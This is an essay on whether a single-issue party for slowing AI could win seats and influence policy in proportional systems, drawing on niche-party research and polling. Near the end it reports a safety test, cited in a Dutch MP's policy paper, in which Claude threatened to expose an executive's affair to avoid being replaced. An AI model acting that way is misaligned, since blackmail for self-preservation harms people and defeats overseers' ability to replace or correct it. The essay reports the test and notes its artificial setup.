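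Bergman and Efe then studied parties that speak for a region or an ethnic group, using 152 results from 64 elections in eight countries between 1968 and 2020. They scored how concentrated each manifesto was on a few niche issues and compared changes in that score with changes in the party's vote. In countries with many parties, those that narrowed their programme tended to gain votes and those that broadened it tended to lose them. The effect was modest. In a parliament with the equivalent of six equal-sized parties, the estimates imply that a rise of 0.1 in the score goes with about 0.4 percentage points more of the vote. Few parties score above 0.5, and beyond roughly that level further narrowing no longer clearly helped. The study detected no effect where two parties competed for the same region's voters.

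The 2006 and 2020 studies do not contradict each other, because softening a party's demands is different from broadening its platform. A party can add a housing policy, for example, without giving up any of its demands on farming. The Party for the Animals has mostly broadened. It now has positions on nearly every issue and still wants to end factory farming. Its vote doubled between 2012 and 2021 while it was broadening, though Labour's collapse may account for much of the increase.

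Researchers disagree more about whether broadening itself helps a party. In *Everything to Everyone* (2014), Zeynep Somer-Topcu argues that European parties gain from a broad appeal if they can keep their existing supporters convinced while attracting new ones. A large party can meet that condition more easily than one known for a single cause. A party's age may also matter. *How Programmatic Profiles of Niche Parties Affect Their Electoral Performance*, a study of Green and extreme-right parties, found that a narrow, distinctive programme helps a party when it first runs, but that this advantage disappears as the party ages.

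An AI-restraint party would probably be closer to the Greens than to the nationalists in these comparisons, because voters would have little reason to trust it on pensions. The safest course is to start narrow and then add related subjects, such as AI's effect on jobs, the electricity that data centres use, and chatbots sold to children. It could do this without softening its demand for limits on the most powerful systems. It could let its members vote freely on defence or taxes, though that would become difficult if a government depended on their votes.

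### Approval without votes

In a 2023 survey for the European Commission, 84% of EU residents said that their country should protect farm animals better. Two years later, 2.1% of Dutch voters chose the Party for the Animals. People who care about animals usually care about other issues too, and most parties promise some improvement in animal welfare. Support for slowing AI may well be similar, with many people in favor but few voting on it. In the US, 64% of people think AI is moving too fast. If the same share of Dutch voters wanted it slowed, and they turned that view into votes at the same rate as for animal welfare, an AI-restraint party would win about 1.6% of the vote and two seats. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that a party can enter the Dutch parliament even if very few of the people who agree with it vote for it.

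Such a party depends on a small group that votes on the issue every time. People who give up meat are reminded of their reasons at every meal and often know others who have done the same, which helps keep that group together. Animal charities have also spent decades building membership lists, and Thieme came to politics from one of these charities. People worried about AI have no comparable daily habit, and many of the most worried use AI at work. They may care just as intensely, but a party would have to do more to keep them together between elections.

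Small victories are also worth less to an AI-restraint party. A hen with more space is better off even if factory farming continues, so the Party for the Animals can do some good with every motion the government carries out and show voters the results after four years. But a Dutch motion in favour of an international pause on advanced AI does not slow AI development by itself.

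## Do small parties change what large parties do?

The British Green Party won 14.9% of the vote at the 1989 European election but no seats, because Britain still used first-past-the-post. Labour and the Conservatives both reacted by trying to look as green as possible. Labour eventually made the issue its own and the Greens declined, according to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester article on Meguid's research. The Greens won only about 3% at the next European election, though infighting also hurt them.

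But research on Green and radical-right parties suggests that large parties sometimes oppose a small party's demands instead of adopting them.

### Ignore, adopt or oppose

Meguid argued that large parties can change an issue's salience and ownership as well as their own position on it, so ignoring a new issue is also a strategy, called dismissive. The theory's other two responses are to adopt the small party's position (accommodative) or oppose it (adversarial).

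Suppose an AI-restraint party has won 4% of the vote in a country with proportional elections. Its main demand is that anyone developing the most powerful AI systems must have a licence, which a regulator could refuse. Some of its voters used to support the Social Democrats, who now have to decide how to respond.

The Social Democrats could ignore the new party. Their manifesto covers housing and pensions, and their leader turns down debates about AI. They haven't changed their position, and voters still see the new party as the one that cares about AI. But people hear little about the subject and conclude that the election is about something else, so the new party loses votes as some of its supporters decide that AI can wait.

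If the Social Democrats adopt the licence instead, they might recruit a well-known computer scientist as a candidate and promise a bill within a year. AI then gets more attention, which would normally help the small party. But the small party's vote falls in this case too, because anyone who wants the licence can vote for a party that may lead the government, and many people will come to see the Social Democrats as the party that will slow AI.

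The Social Democrats could also oppose the licence, warn that it would send jobs abroad, and promise faster permits for data centres. This would draw more attention to AI and make the difference between the parties obvious. People who want AI slowed would know whom to vote for, and the small party would gain votes.

| Response | Salience of AI | Large party's position | Issue ownership | Small party's vote | Prospects for the licence |
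|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Little changed |
| Adopt | Rises | Moves closer | Passes to the large party | Falls | Better |
| Oppose | Rises | Moves away | Small party's hold grows | Rises | Worse, at least at first |

The last column, which is not part of Meguid's theory, shows the founders' problem. No response by a single large party gives the small party both more votes and the policy it wants.

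Voters also have to believe that a large party is sincere when it adopts a small party's position. If the Social Democrats adopt it only after voters have come to see the issue as the small party's, their speeches will mostly promote the small party. A large party that wants to take over the issue therefore has good reason to do so early.

### When two large parties disagree

Most countries have at least two large parties, and they may respond differently. If the Social Democrats adopt the licence and the Conservatives attack it, both make AI more prominent. The small party's vote then depends on whether the adoption or the attack is more forceful. *Position, Salience, and Ownership*, the theory chapter of Meguid's (2008) book, describes the success or failure of niche parties as largely a by-product of this competition between mainstream parties.

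A large party that isn't losing voters to the newcomer can try to help it. Before the 2000 US presidential election, the Republican Leadership Council paid for television advertisements praising the environmental record of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, because most of his support came from Democrats. In the invented example, the Conservatives might attack the AI-restraint party every week, mainly so that it stays in the news and takes votes from the Social Democrats. The small party would grow but help elect a government that opposed its policy.

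Meguid tested the theory on the votes of Green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 2000. Large parties' strategies explained the small parties' results better than electoral rules, social conditions or the older theories based on position alone did.

One weakness of this test is that large parties choose their strategies with the small party's prospects in mind. They may ignore a party that is already fading, which makes ignoring it look more effective than it is, or adopt the demands of one that is rising fast, which makes adoption look less effective than it is. The theory also seems to fit more than niche parties. *The strategies of party competition* (Albertazzi, Bonansinga and Vampa, 2021) applies the same three strategies to relations between parties of any kind, including in local politics. This extension is useful for an AI-restraint party because,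 in a parliament with many parties, another small party could take over its issue.

### Losing the votes and getting the policy

The National Front, a British far-right party, never won a seat in parliament. In the 1970s the Conservatives were losing some voters to it and responded by adopting part of its programme. According to Meguid's book *Party Competition between Unequals*, the Conservatives' proposals included tighter immigration controls and an end to some citizenship obligations towards people from former Commonwealth countries. Margaret Thatcher spoke of Britain being "swamped". After the Conservatives won the 1979 election, the Front fell apart, and in 1981 parliament passed a law that narrowed the right to British citizenship.

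This is an ugly example, but it shows how adoption can destroy a party while achieving some of its aims. The UK Independence Party declined similarly after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The National Front example also shows that a large party need not adopt the whole demand. The National Front wanted to expel immigrants already living in Britain, and the Conservatives won back its voters without doing so.

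Partial adoption could do very little for AI restraint. The Social Democrats might create the licence without letting the regulator refuse one, and most voters would never read the bill closely enough to notice. If the small party then lost its seats, nobody in parliament would have much reason to point this out, and a later government could weaken the law further without losing votes to a rival. Founders who would be happy for their party to disappear should therefore want the law or treaty in force first.

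### Greens and the radical right

Meguid tested how the behaviour of large parties affects the votes of small ones. Founders also need to know whether a small party's success changes how large parties behave. Much of the research on this uses the Manifesto Project, an academic database whose coders divide each manifesto into short statements and sort them into 56 categories. Researchers can use these to calculate how much of a manifesto deals with an issue and which side it takes.

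In *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts*, Abou-Chadi (2016) used this database to study social democratic, liberal, conservative and Christian democratic parties in 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011. The study compares each party with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries can't explain the results. The table gives the average change in a large party's manifesto for each additional percentage point the niche party won at the previous election.

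| Party that gained one point | Share of the manifesto on its issue | Position on its issue (scale of −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Radical right | Up 0.085 points on multiculturalism | 0.032 towards the radical right |
| Green | Down 0.456 points on the environment | No clear change |

Large parties moved towards the radical right and talked more about its subject. When Green parties did well, however, large parties talked less about the environment and did not become greener. A five-point gain for the Greens would imply a drop of about 2.3 points in the share of a large party's manifesto given to the environment, which is usually only a few per cent. Parties on the right cut back the most, but those on the left did too.

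Abou-Chadi attributes the contrast partly to the kind of issue. Almost everyone wants a clean environment, so parties compete over who would look after it best, whereas voters disagree about how much immigration to allow. Voters concerned about the environment are also much more likely to consider a Green party the best at handling it than voters concerned about immigration are to say the same of a radical-right party. In surveys from six countries, 42% of people who named the environment as one of the two most important problems chose a Green party, while only 16% of those who named immigration chose a radical-right party. A large party that talks about the environment may therefore send voters to the Greens, while one that talks about immigration can hope to gain voters, especially people who are left-wing on economics but want less immigration.

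Public opinion is unlikely to explain the Green result. If voters had become more worried about the environment, the Greens would have gained votes and the other parties would have talked about the environment more, not less. The main measure of environmental emphasis also counts statements about productivity, but the drop remained when Abou-Chadi counted only statements in favour of environmental protection.

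A more serious objection is that the model has few controls for changes over time that affected all countries. It controls for national income and for the years after Chernobyl, but not for each period separately. If large parties lost interest in the environment during the 1990s for some other reason while Green parties kept growing, that could explain part of the result. Large parties devoted about 1.9 points more of their manifestos to the environment after Chernobyl, enough to offset the effect of a four-point gain by the Greens. Other things changed after 1986 too, but it seems that an accident can lead large parties to pay more attention to an issue even when a small party's votes have the opposite effect.

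Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries (2014), in *Going green*, are more optimistic about what a Green party can do. Using the same kind of data for 19 Western European countries between 1980 and 2010, they argue that a party takes up the environment when the Greens threaten its own votes and when political and economic conditions make the issue likely to win votes. Their analysis relies partly on comparing different countries and parties. Where people care a lot about nature, the Greens will do well and the other parties will talk about nature, even if neither causes the other. Abou-Chadi's method removes this problem, which is a good reason to give it more weight on the average effect. But a party that is losing far more voters to the Greens than its rivals are could respond differently from the average.

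Newer research also finds that ownership discourages other parties from taking up an issue. *Spatial contagion and party competition on environmental issue salience* (Curini and Pinto, 2025) covers about 130 elections in 28 European countries between 2002 and 2021. Where no Green party competed, when one party wrote more about the environment, its rivals tended to do the same. This copying accounted for about a quarter of the total effect of public concern on manifestos. Where a Green party competed, Curini and Pinto could not detect any copying. They also found no sign that a better result for the Greens led other parties to write more about the environment.

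Countries without a Green party may differ in other ways from countries with one, and the database can miss very small Green parties. Other parties also seemed to respond less to public concern where a Green party competed, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the finding about copying fits Abou-Chadi's account. Founding a party to promote an issue may give other parties a reason to avoid that issue.

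### What changes when a party gets in

Public opinion can confound the evidence that large parties copy the radical right. If voters turn against immigration, radical-right parties will gain and large parties will become stricter, even if neither pays any attention to the other. *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions* (Abou-Chadi and Krause 2018) addresses this with a regression discontinuity design, since public opinion should be much the same whether a radical-right party narrowly enters parliament or narrowly fails.

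A study of 23 European countries between 1980 and 2014 found that after a radical-right party entered parliament, large parties on both the left and the right moved clearly towards its position at the next election. The average shift was about twice the standard deviation of all shifts in the data, and roughly as large as the gap between the main Dutch centre-right and centre-left parties in 2010.

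Abou-Chadi and Krause think even one seat can matter this much because it makes the small party a lasting threat. Its supporters no longer need to fear wasting their votes, and large parties that had hoped it would collapse have to accept that it will probably be there at the next election.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the main estimate, only 32 observations come from cases where the radical right had just cleared the electoral threshold, compared with 214 where it had just missed it. An effect this large from so few cases is probably an overestimate, though the effect remained when the researchers changed their method. The estimate also combines high thresholds like Germany's with very low ones like the Netherlands', where a new party may have a single member and pose no threat to larger parties.

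Voters may also react to a new party. *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash* (Arend, Ellger and Valentim, 2025) examines German election results from 1969 to 2017. After the Greens entered a state parliament, the Christian Democrats gained between 1.3 and 1.56 percentage points in that state at the next federal election, compared with places where the Greens had not entered. Polls from 12 Western European countries show a similar rise for centre-right parties after Greens entered parliament.

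A 1983 survey suggests that conservative voters objected more to how the Greens behaved than to their policies. Green members brought knitting, flowers and banners to parliamentary sessions, ignored the dress code, and gave up their seats partway through the term so others could take a turn. An AI-restraint party could avoid some of this hostility by behaving conventionally. But stunts are among the few cheap ways for a tiny party to get on television, and its first members may not want to give them up.

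### One more seat on the council

Manifestos are only promises, and a party can influence decisions without changing anyone's manifesto. In *Shades of Brown and Green*, Folke (2014) measured how party representation affects policy in Sweden's roughly 290 municipalities, whose councils are elected by proportional representation. The last seat often depends on a handful of votes, so Folke compared councils where a party barely won an extra seat with councils where it barely missed one.

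In the 2009 version of the study, Folke counted a result as close if a shift of 0.25% of the vote would have changed the party's number of seats. He measured environmental policy by a magazine's yearly ranking of municipalities, which was based on steps such as recycling programmes and environmental audits. A one-percentage-point increase in the Greens' share of seats, at the expense of most other parties, raised a municipality's score by about two percentage points.

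Two municipalities with 41-seat councils illustrate the result. In 1994 the Greens won 3.69% of the vote in Forshaga and got two seats, while in Årjäng they won 3.55% and got one. Over the next term, Forshaga averaged 46% of the maximum score and Årjäng 35%. By Folke's estimates, the extra Green seat accounts for about five points of that gap.

The distribution of seats also affected immigration policy. Swedish municipalities negotiate with the national immigration agency over how many refugees to accept. If one per cent of the seats moved from the pro-immigration Liberals to New Democracy, an anti-immigration party, an average municipality took about ten fewer refugees a year.

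The Conservatives also appeared to improve the environmental score, although voters considered them one of the least green parties, so the estimates may reflect a fair amount of chance. Folke found no clear effect on the tax rate, but the margins of error were too wide to rule one out. *The Power of Parties* (Fiva, Sørensen and Folke, 2018), a related study of Norwegian municipalities, found that a larger left-wing party led to higher property taxes and more spending on childcare.

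Folke also tested whether a party's first seat had a special effect, as it should if a Green member's mere presence made the rest of the council more aware of the environment. The first seat had no special effect, and if anything the Greens gained more influence from later seats. The study that found a large effect when a radical-right party entered a national parliament measured something different, so the two results need not conflict. A large party may rewrite its manifesto because it fears losing voters to a newcomer, whereas a newcomer on a council has to bargain, which two members can do better than one.

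The council results make Abou-Chadi's findings on the Greens somewhat less discouraging. Large parties might avoid talking about the environment during a campaign and still give the Greens a recycling programme in return for their votes. Such deals are fairly easy in Swedish councils because the parties that govern together don't have to vote together on everything. Otjes found a different kind of influence in the Dutch parliament, where the Party for the Animals drew attention to agriculture in debates but not in its rivals' manifestos.

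National AI policy would be harder to bargain over. A green information campaign costs a municipality very little, but a country that refuses a licence to a large AI company could lose investment and jobs. A closer equivalent would be planning permission for data centres, which Swedish municipalities control. One or two council members might well get conditions attached to a new site, though this would do little to slow AI elsewhere.

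### Would large parties take up AI restraint or drop it?

Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, just as nearly everyone wants clean air, so a large party can promise "safe AI" without accepting any limit on development. People disagree much more about whether to slow AI down, which makes a pause or a ban more like immigration policy. A small party that campaigns for safety in general makes it easy for other parties to agree and do nothing. If it asks for a specific limit, they have to take a side, though some will oppose the limit.

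The case for founding a party is strongest if the new party would take most of its votes from one large party. Suppose it polls at 5%, and four of those five points come from the Social Democrats, who expect a close election. The Social Democrats then have an obvious reason to adopt the licence. If the new party instead takes one point from each of five rivals, none of them loses enough to justify a quarrel with the AI industry. Support for AI restraint comes from both left and right. Although this helps a campaign find allies, it could also spread its party's votes across several rivals and make the party easier for each of them to ignore.

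Large parties are also more likely to respond if they think they can gain from the issue. Right-wing parties moved further towards the radical right partly because they could govern with it and win over some left-wing voters. A centre-left party might see a similar opportunity in conservative voters who distrust technology companies or fear for their jobs. Abou-Chadi found that parties which had just lost votes reacted more strongly to the radical right's success, so the best time to approach a large party may be soon after a bad election. Recent losses made no such difference to how parties reacted to green success, so this timing would help only if AI restraint proves more like immigration than the environment.

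The opposite risk is greatest if the small party becomes the only one that people associate with AI. No party owns the issue in the United States, and probably none does in most of Europe, so a large party could take it up without helping a rival. A new party with AI in its name could change that within one campaign. Politicians in other parties who privately favour limits might then face colleagues who see raising the subject as promoting a competitor. Supporting the new party's policy would be even more embarrassing if the party also had a reputation for odd behaviour.

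Founders could reduce this risk by sharing the issue with larger parties. Their members of parliament could draft bills for those parties to introduce, let them take the credit, and offer votes on the budget in return for a licensing law. The small party would probably lose some support, since voters may not notice who wrote the bill, so a party that badly wants to survive will find this hard to do.

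Campaigners could also press the existing parties before founding their own, while voters don't yet associate the issue with any one party and the parties still have reason to copy one another. A credible threat to found a new party might be more useful than the party itself. If the new party runs and wins 0.4% of the vote, the large parties will know how few people vote on AI, which they could only guess before.

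## Is there a vote for AI restraint?

Pollsters have asked people whether they worry about AI far more often than whether they would base their vote on it. A nurse in Utrecht might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but name hospital staffing as the issue that matters most to her. Even if she named AI, she might still vote for her usual party. An AI-restraint party can count only on people who worry about AI, put the issue first and would change their vote over it.

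### Worry is common

In 2026 the European Commission asked EU residents to choose between two statements about AI, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. The survey found that 80% agreed AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, while only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety.

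This wording makes the first answer easy to choose, because "some constraints" on developers would require no sacrifice from the respondent. Someone content with the AI Act could choose it. In a YouGov survey of seven EU countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, most people put effective regulation ahead of encouraging development, while between 11% and 20% preferred to let companies develop AI freely (Euronews, 2025). But neither survey included a question about whether AI should be slowed down.

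Many of the worries Europeans report concern the AI products they use. The European Commission (2026) lists privacy (39%), wrong information (36%) and misuse (32%) among the concerns that hold people back from using AI. Ordinary regulation or better products could ease all of these. In Germany, *TechnikRadar 2026* (acatech, 2026) found that pessimism about technology had not risen and that the public accepts AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

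Worry also varies by region. Optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, although worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited, probably in part because it covered different countries.

American polls measure opinion about AI's speed more directly, though they don't show what a Dutch or German party's own voters think. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, a quarter were content with the pace and 8% thought it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer, which about 16% chose. Even so, 63% said "too quickly", so the majority doesn't seem to depend on pushing undecided people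 into an answer.

The wording of a survey question affects the share of Americans who are positive about AI more than the share who are negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

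Roser also reports a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question itself introduces the danger, and people can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any catastrophe. The 38% is a better guide to how many people take the threat seriously, though respondents did not have to weigh it against rent or health care.

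### Few people put AI first

Surveys that make people choose between issues give very different results depending on how they ask. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Germany. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. That figure is encouraging for anyone founding a party, but people could name several concerns, and the question asked about the future, which favors a danger that has mostly not happened yet.

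Questions about the present are closer to what voters decide on. The EU's opinion survey, Eurobarometer (2026), asks respondents for up to two issues facing their country "at the moment". In Germany, Ipsos' *Politische Meinungslage in Deutschland* (2026) asks people which of 15 topics matters most to them personally at present. AI was not among the seven topics that reached the top three in at least one month between April 2022 and April 2026 (the cost of living, the economy, immigration, crime, health care, the environment, and poverty and inequality).

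Even on familiar issues, a poll's method can change which concern comes first. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026), 36% of Germans called inequality one of the main issues in April, making it the country's top concern. In Ipsos' German report, where people chose what mattered most to them, the cost of living came first, chosen by roughly one person in five. An AI-restraint party should therefore be wary of any poll that lets people tick AI as one of several worries.

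The German report allows a rough guess at how AI might score. Among supporters of the three largest parties, five topics account for about 60% of first choices, and the other ten share the remaining 40%, an average of about 4% each. If AI were a typical topic in this lower group, perhaps one German in 25 would put it first. The true figure could easily be much lower, because the group also includes health care and crime, which have both been in the top three.

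Groups this small are hard to measure. Roser left out opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because careless or dishonest answers can distort them badly. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. An error of that kind hardly matters when 64% of people hold a view, but it could hide or invent a group of 2%, which is about the size an AI-restraint party needs to measure.

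### Who would change their vote?

Many voters are willing to leave their party. Ipsos asked Germans in early 2026 how they had voted in February 2025 and how they would vote now. The Christian Democrats had kept only 65% of their voters. About 10% had moved to the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and 13% were undecided or would not vote. The Social Democrats had kept 73% of their voters, the Greens 82% and the AfD 95%. A new party would therefore find many voters willing to switch, though most of those who had already switched had chosen a party they knew.

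Voters who care most about an issue don't all support the party most associated with it. Among Green supporters in the German surveys, 30% named the environment as their most important topic, compared with 9% of Social Democrats and 6% of Christian Democrats. After adjusting for the number of supporters each party had in the sample, Green supporters made up about 45% of the party supporters who put the environment first, and AfD supporters made up almost 70% of those who put immigration first.

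These rates are probably close to the most a new party could achieve. The Greens have had more than 40 years to become the party of the environment, and a vote for them is unlikely to be wasted. A new party for AI restraint would also fail to win over voters who rank AI as their top issue because they want their country to build more of it.

Asking people whether they would vote for a party that promised to limit AI would almost certainly overstate its support, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes and a hypothetical party has no candidates to put them off. A better poll would list the new party alongside the real ones, then ask its supporters whether they would still choose it if they expected it to win no seats.

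### An illustration for the Netherlands and Germany

Multiplying the share of voters who put AI first by the share of them who would switch gives a rough estimate of the new party's vote. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. The low and middle values are guesses. The high case combines the 4% average for a lesser topic with the Greens' 45%, and the last row shows the result if AI became about as important to voters as the environment is now. The Dutch figures use the German assumptions. Vote counts are rounded and based on the number of votes cast in 2025.

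| Case | Put AI first | Would switch | Share of the vote | Netherlands (0.67% needed) | Germany (5% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 5,000 votes, no seat | 25,000 votes, no seat |
| Middle | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 53,000 votes, no seat | 250,000 votes, no seat |
| High | 4% | 45% | 1.8% | 190,000 votes, at least two seats | 890,000 votes, no seat |
| AI as important as the environment | 10% | 45% | 4.5% | 476,000 votes, at least six seats | 2.2 million votes, no seat |

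The high case gives 36 times as many votes as the low one, so the middle row is very uncertain. The difference between the two countries is more reliable. If a quarter of the voters who put AI first switched to an AI restraint party, it could enter the Dutch parliament if about 2.7% of voters put AI first. In Germany, 20% would have to, about as many as now choose the cost of living. The Dutch figure is within the range of reasonable guesses, but the German one is far above it. A German party could still win a seat in the European Parliament with 1.8% of the vote, as long as Germany has no threshold there.

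The multiplication could seriously underestimate the party's vote because it leaves out people who would vote for the party but care more about something else. About 70% of Green supporters and 72% of AfD supporters named a topic other than their party's signature issue. If an AI-restraint party drew even half of its votes from such people, the middle case would double to 1% and the Dutch party would win a seat. But the Greens and the AfD offer these voters a whole programme, unlike a party with one demand.

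Correcting other errors would lower the estimate, especially in Germany, where some supporters would choose a safer party because they expected the new one to miss the 5% threshold. The earlier comparison with animal welfare gave a Dutch AI-restraint party about 1.6%, which is close to the high case here, but a new party should probably expect less than one with two decades of experience.

### Does AI split the existing parties?

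*Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), by Catherine de Vries and Sara Hobolt, offers a theory of when parties benefit from raising a new issue. It compares party politics to a market in which a few large firms face smaller challengers. The large parties have won elections on the left-right divide and have little reason to raise other issues. A challenger that has never governed has less to lose, so it can act as an "issue entrepreneur" by taking up a neglected issue and adopting a distinctive position on it.

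A neglected issue suits a challenger party when it divides the large parties' own voters, so that a leader who takes either side loses some of them. It must also be hard to place on the left-right spectrum, because otherwise an existing party can add it to its programme and take the benefit. European integration met both conditions in many countries. Conservative parties included business owners who wanted a single market and nationalists who disliked Brussels, and social democratic parties were also divided over the EU. Leaders of both preferred to talk about taxes, which left the issue to challengers.

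A political entrepreneur would do better if AI divided voters within each party than if it divided the parties from each other. If nearly everyone on the left wanted AI slowed and nearly everyone on the right wanted it sped up, a left-wing party could adopt the cause without losing many voters.

The best recent figures on this question are American. In late May, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI, and in September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reported how many people thought the risks were very serious.

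| Americans who say that | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov |
| They are more concerned than excited (June 2026) | 56% | – | 49% | Pew, in Roser |
| AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | 76% | – | 54% | Labow |

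Republicans come closest to the kind of division de Vries and Hobolt describe. Their president favours building AI at full speed, while 54% of Republicans think it is developing too quickly. A challenger in a proportional system could try to exploit a similar division between a party's leader and its voters. Democrats are more united, so their leaders could demand slower development without offending many supporters.

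The gap between the parties on speed was five points in the YouGov poll and 22 in the AP-NORC poll about four months later. Differences in pollsters and methods could explain much of the increase. If the gap really is growing, American voters are starting to divide on the issue along party lines, and the opening for an entrepreneur is shrinking. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports agreement across parties, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saying that the government has done too little to regulate AI.

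In Europe, careful regulation has too much support, at 80%, to divide voters usefully. A pause or a ban would divide them more sharply, but the European figures don't show whether the disagreement would be between parties or within them. If European voters resemble American ones, the centre-right would be more deeply split, and the centre-left would be more likely to take over the cause.

Large parties can also absorb parts of the issue. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar weight to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In Europe, social democrats could take up worker protection, Greens the electricity use of data centres, and conservatives competition with China. That would leave an AI-restraint party with the demand to limit how powerful AI systems may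 become, which fits none of these programmes and which voters have thought about least.

When a large party is divided over AI, an entrepreneur party can more easily keep its own voters, but the large party is less likely to pass a law limiting AI. Founders who mainly want legislation might therefore hope that a governing party can take up AI restraint without splitting, even though that would make it a rather poor cause for an entrepreneur.

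Distrust of the existing parties may help a new party even where people agree on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither major party to do a good job on AI. However, the Pirates' record suggests that voters won through distrust are hard to keep.

### What could make people vote on it?

AI itself has become vastly more capable since 2023, yet American concern has barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

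| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern about AI jumped only once, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people first tried a capable chatbot. It did not rise measurably over the next three years as AI improved. The survey question measures mood rather than priorities, so AI may have become more important to voters even though their concern stayed flat. Still, it seems unwise to assume that better systems will frighten voters into action.

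Job losses would probably reach more voters than any other event. GZERO Media reports that pessimism was generally greatest in advanced economies, where people especially fear for office and entry-level jobs. Layoffs are also easier to campaign on than a future danger because they happen at a known time to identifiable people. But a translator who loses work to AI may tell a pollster that the most important issue is the economy, and then vote for whichever party promises better unemployment pay or retraining. The AI-restraint party would have to persuade the translator that the remedy is to slow the technology and not just share its profits.

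An accident would be closer to the party's own argument, particularly one in which a system acted against its operators' instructions. Germans who accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker might find such a case especially disturbing. Even so, single events may move fewer votes than campaigners hope. *Wahlmotive bei der Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, found that the main issues, party programmes, possible coalitions and trust in the parties all influenced voters more than the violent attacks and the bitter week of parliamentary votes on migration during the campaign.

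That comparison may understate how much an AI accident could shift votes. By 2025 Germans had argued about immigration for a decade, and most had already chosen a party partly on that basis, so another attack gave them little new reason to switch. Far fewer people have fixed views on which party should handle AI. An accident could also change votes indirectly, by making AI one of the main issues on which people judge the parties.

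Timing would matter as much as scale. The event that triggered the Swedish Pirates' rise came less than two months before the election they did well in. A Dutch party could also hope for an election while people were still angry, since early elections are common in the Netherlands, and it would need few votes to win a seat.

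## Which parties in proportional parliaments already argue for AI restraint, and what have they won?

On 25 June 2026 Laurens Dassen, the only member of the Dutch lower house for the pan-European party Volt, proposed a non-proliferation treaty for dangerous AI, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. In a committee debate the same day, he asked whether the government would try to bring companies like the American AI developer Anthropic to the Netherlands. Dassen wants tighter control over AI, but he also wants Europe to build more of it. The Dutch government has so far been much keener on building AI than on controlling it.

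Volt began in 2017 as a movement for closer European integration, so its votes in the 2025 election are not evidence of demand for AI restraint. But those votes gave Dassen a seat from which to argue for it.

A party focused on AI may not want to limit it. Japan's Team Mirai and Denmark's Synthetic Party are two examples. An artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot, Leader Lars, as its figurehead, and used AI to generate its programme from the texts of Danish fringe parties. The party collected only a handful of the declarations it needed to get on the ballot.

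### Dassen's paper

Any member of the Dutch lower house can submit an *initiatiefnota*, a policy paper asking the House to support a list of proposals. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* begins with a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude had access to a company's email. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it, and it threatened to reveal his affair. Dassen asks what would happen if people tried to switch off a system that ran the power grid, when they can't reliably switch off one that sorts email. Anthropic had invented the company and left the model few other options, so the test is better evidence of what such a system can do than of what it usually does.

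Dassen mainly complains that parliament hardly discusses AI. By his count, members tabled their first motions on AI in 2022, three out of a record 5,010. The number has since risen to about 25 a year, only around half a per cent of the total. Over the same period members tabled 916 motions on asylum. The coalition agreement mentions asylum 31 times and AI twice.

The content of the motions is more discouraging for AI restraint than their number. Forty were mainly about AI's opportunities. In these, members typically asked for more AI in schools, hospitals and government, and in seven they asked for looser rules. Members expressed some concern in another 29, but asked the government to regulate in only eight of those. The count probably leaves out motions on related subjects, since members were already tabling motions about government algorithms before 2022. Even so, a wider search would have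 to find hundreds more to bring the total close to the number on asylum.

Some of Dassen's proposals would restrain AI development, and others would speed it up. The second column of this table shows whether each proposal would slow companies down, which is the test used earlier.

| Dassen's proposal | Likely effect on the development of more powerful AI |
|---|---|
| A non-proliferation treaty on the nuclear model | Slows it if the treaty binds the leading countries |
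| A ban on AI that is too great a risk to human dignity | Depends on which systems the ban covers |
| Official testing before a model's release | Slows it if the testers can refuse approval |
| Checks built into AI chips | None alone, but a treaty would need them |
| Closing the EU market to persistent rule-breakers | Small, through lost revenue |
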